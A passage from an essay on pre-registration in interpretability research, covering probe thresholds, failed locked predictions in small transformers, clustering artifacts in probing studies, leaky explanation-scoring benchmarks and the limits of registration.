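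The redesign also nearly went ahead with the wrong threshold. Each item now had two possible answers, so Sion first assumed that a probe with no information would get both items in a pair right a quarter of the time. But the right answer switched between the two items, so a probe that always switched its answer would get both right half the time by luck and both wrong otherwise. In a simulation, such a probe passed under the original rule every time. Sion corrected the rule before collecting the data, but pre-registration would have preserved the mistake if nobody had noticed it.

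### Two locked predictions

A study of small transformers in seven domains, published online in June 2026 without peer review, started with the hypothesis that a network's activations contain a feature exactly when the network needs it to predict the next token. For two of the domains, the author committed predictions to a public code repository before generating or downloading the data.

The first domain was maze paths. The next step depends only on the current square and the goal, so the starting square should fade from the activations. The author pre-registered the prediction that a probe for the starting square would score at most 0.10 higher on the trained network than on an untrained one, but it scored 0.152 higher. The author then revised the hypothesis, proposing that networks also carry forward information from fixed positions early in the input, whether or not it is useful.

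The second domain was web server logs. The revised hypothesis predicted that the activations would retain the size of the first request in a session, and they did, with a gap of 0.168. It also predicted that they would not contain a running count of large responses, again with a limit of 0.10, but the gap was 0.291.

The count tends to rise as a session goes on, so the probe might have been detecting position in the session rather than the count. After seeing the result, the author controlled for this by probing at a single position and by removing what position could predict. The gap fell to 0.220, still more than twice the limit. A control added afterwards is usually a reason for suspicion, but this one gave the author's prediction another chance to succeed, and it still failed.

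The maze result suggested the idea of carrying information forward, so only the logs can be used to test it. The baseline was just an untrained network, so the gaps from that baseline can't separate a count of responses from other regularities in the logs. Locking the limits in advance did prevent the author from deciding afterwards that 0.152 was close enough to zero. Failed predictions can also redirect a study, as when Nadaf expected to find decoding without steering and mostly found steering without decoding.

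### Labelling the status of each analysis

Few studies consist of one registered test. Merin's has dozens of analyses, and an appendix lists the status and outcome of each. These are the main labels:

| Status | Meaning | Example of an outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-registered | Merin froze the thresholds and labels before the run | A gain of 6.4 points against a bar of 8.25, so "unclear" |
| Post hoc, rule before running | Merin thought of the analysis later but wrote down how to read it before seeing the result | A probe on the full activations still read the copied digit at only 0.16 to 0.24 |
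| Exploratory | The code fixed a decision rule before the data, but without a frozen registration | A probe could read a copied digit only at the digit's own token |
| Pilot | A run to design a later registration, with no decision rule | The model used an unwritten fact at one token but not at a later one |
| Post hoc, no rule | Merin chose the analysis and its reading afterwards | The sum of two numbers was easier to read than their difference |

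The appendix also records changes between registered studies. In one study of whether a model had combined two numbers, the score was 0.118, below the threshold of 0.15. Merin then registered a second study with a threshold of 0.025. Results on word problems passed this threshold but would have failed the first. A paper that described only the second study could truthfully have reported a successful pre-registered test.

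Another entry in the appendix records that Merin replaced a test because it failed where it should have succeeded. Merin applied the test just before a model wrote down the sum or difference of two digits, when the value was certainly present, but the test did not report a computed value. The activations encoded the pair of digits so well that a probe could read even random functions of them with 99% to 100% accuracy, so the real answer could not stand out. The new test measures how much of the variation in the activations each candidate value explains. Merin froze it and checked it on new problems and a second model before using it.

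### Registered tests can still be invalid

A researcher can follow a registration exactly and still measure the wrong thing. In *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, Dunn and Eida (2025) collected 100 English sentences for each of five constructions, such as the passive. Probes trained on a Pythia model's activations distinguished the constructions with F-scores of 0.88 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. Dunn and Eida then used a clustering algorithm to split each set of 100 into two groups, and trained probes to distinguish the groups. These probes scored 0.94 to 0.99, apart from one set that the algorithm did not split. When Dunn and Eida subtracted the activations for a shuffled version of each sentence, to reduce the influence of vocabulary, the scores were 0.79 to 0.87 for the real constructions and 0.93 to 0.99 for the groups the algorithm had made.

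Dunn and Eida found no grammatical difference between the groups. One group included "You can change the color of a control" and the other included "You change the layout by moving the fields to predefined drop areas". They conclude that the model has "hallucinated" constructions that people don't have, and that probing studies are biased towards confirming whatever the researcher proposes.

The second conclusion is better supported than the first. The algorithm formed the groups from the same activations that the probe then read. It finds two centres, c₁ and c₂, and puts a sentence with activations x in the first group if x is closer to c₁. This is the same as checking whether

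2(c₂ − c₁) · x < |c₂|² − |c₁|²

The left side is a weighted sum of activations, which is what a linear probe computes, so some linear probe can always reproduce the split. A high score shows that the sentences differ along some strong direction in the activations, but that direction could correspond to topic or style rather than a construction.

Pre-registration would not have exposed this. A researcher could save the two centres, use them to label new sentences, predict an F-score above 0.9, and run one probe at one layer. The prediction would probably succeed, and it would succeed again for anyone who repeated the test. The result can be evidence about grammar only if the labels come from a source other than the activations.

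Dunn and Eida also asked GPT-4 to pick out examples of constructions with made-up names, such as the "Pristine Exemplar construction". Each prompt gave it six sentences that all used the same real construction and asked it to pick three. GPT-4 sorted pairs of sentences consistently 90% to 95% of the time, whichever name the prompt used. This is less impressive than it sounds because, with 100 prompts for each name, most pairs would have appeared together at most once, and a pair that appears only once can't be sorted inconsistently. A pre-registered threshold of 90% might therefore have been easy to pass by chance.

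Widely used test items can have hidden flaws too. Researchers often break activations down into "features" and have one language model describe when each feature is active. A second model then judges whether marked words in sample texts fit the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that the marks in a common set of these samples reveal the answers, because genuine examples nearly always have the middle word marked. A rule that checked only whether the middle word was marked averaged 97.9% accuracy over genuine and false examples, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the descriptions. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software's code, and the rule's score would be 88.0% if the false examples had random marks. Researchers who pre-registered this evaluation in good faith would have committed to a test that a simple rule can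 pass without using the descriptions.

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call for shared guidelines for checking studies of network internals, including tests on random models and reports of negative cases. But they warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, which is also true of pre-registering a study.

### Exploration, dates and easy predictions

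One objection to pre-registration is that it discourages exploratory work. Sion's exploratory analyses revealed more about the probe than the registered test did, and nobody could have listed them all beforehand. The usual reply is that registration applies only to the tests a researcher presents as confirmation. Separating exploration from confirmation is also cheaper here than in medicine, because a program can generate new mazes or stories in minutes, whereas a trial needs new patients. Sion's whole series cost about $4 in computing. Fresh data are harder to get for studies of natural text. Registering too early can also waste test data. Sion used up a sealed test set on a probe that could not read the names of the states. A pilot with a positive control would probably have revealed this problem.

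A second objection is that an author can fake a pre-registration. The dates in a code repository come from the author's computer, and the author can change them. Someone could also run an experiment privately and then register the matching prediction, or register several predictions and publish only the one that succeeded. Digital fingerprints of files (hashes) can show that a file hasn't changed since its fingerprint was recorded, but not what the author already knew by then. Sion acknowledges that the seal on its test data was a procedural safeguard that an administrator could have bypassed.

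Posting the plan on a platform run by someone else establishes its date. Predicting results for data that do not exist yet, or having another group hold the test set, also makes it harder to look at the data before writing the plan. Even a private record has some value, because most of the problem probably comes from honest researchers who forget how many things they tried. But a private record is much weaker evidence for readers who have reason to doubt the author.

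The third objection is that authors will choose predictions that can hardly fail. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four numerical bars for judging whether a description of a small network is correct. McCann built the description from the trained network's own weights, so when the two were compared, one bar passed by construction and two more passed because the prediction and the measurement were mathematically the same quantity. Only the fourth bar, a comparison of outputs, tested the description, and it failed with an error 1.74 times the limit. McCann reports all of this, but a summary saying only that "three of four pre-registered bars passed" would have been true and misleading. The first three bars could fail when McCann applied the description to separately trained networks, and all three did.

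A registration can answer this objection by stating how often the test would pass if the claim were false. Merin did this for the replacement test, which measures how far activations follow a change from addition to subtraction. Merin simulated 420 sets of activations that mixed the input numbers in various ways but never computed the answer. The highest score was 0.19, so Merin multiplied that by 1.5 and rounded up to set the passing score at 0.30. None of 420 new simulations passed, though 1 of 270 did in a later design with its own passing score. These rates cover only the rival explanations Merin thought to simulate, and a surface feature missing from the simulations could pass more often.
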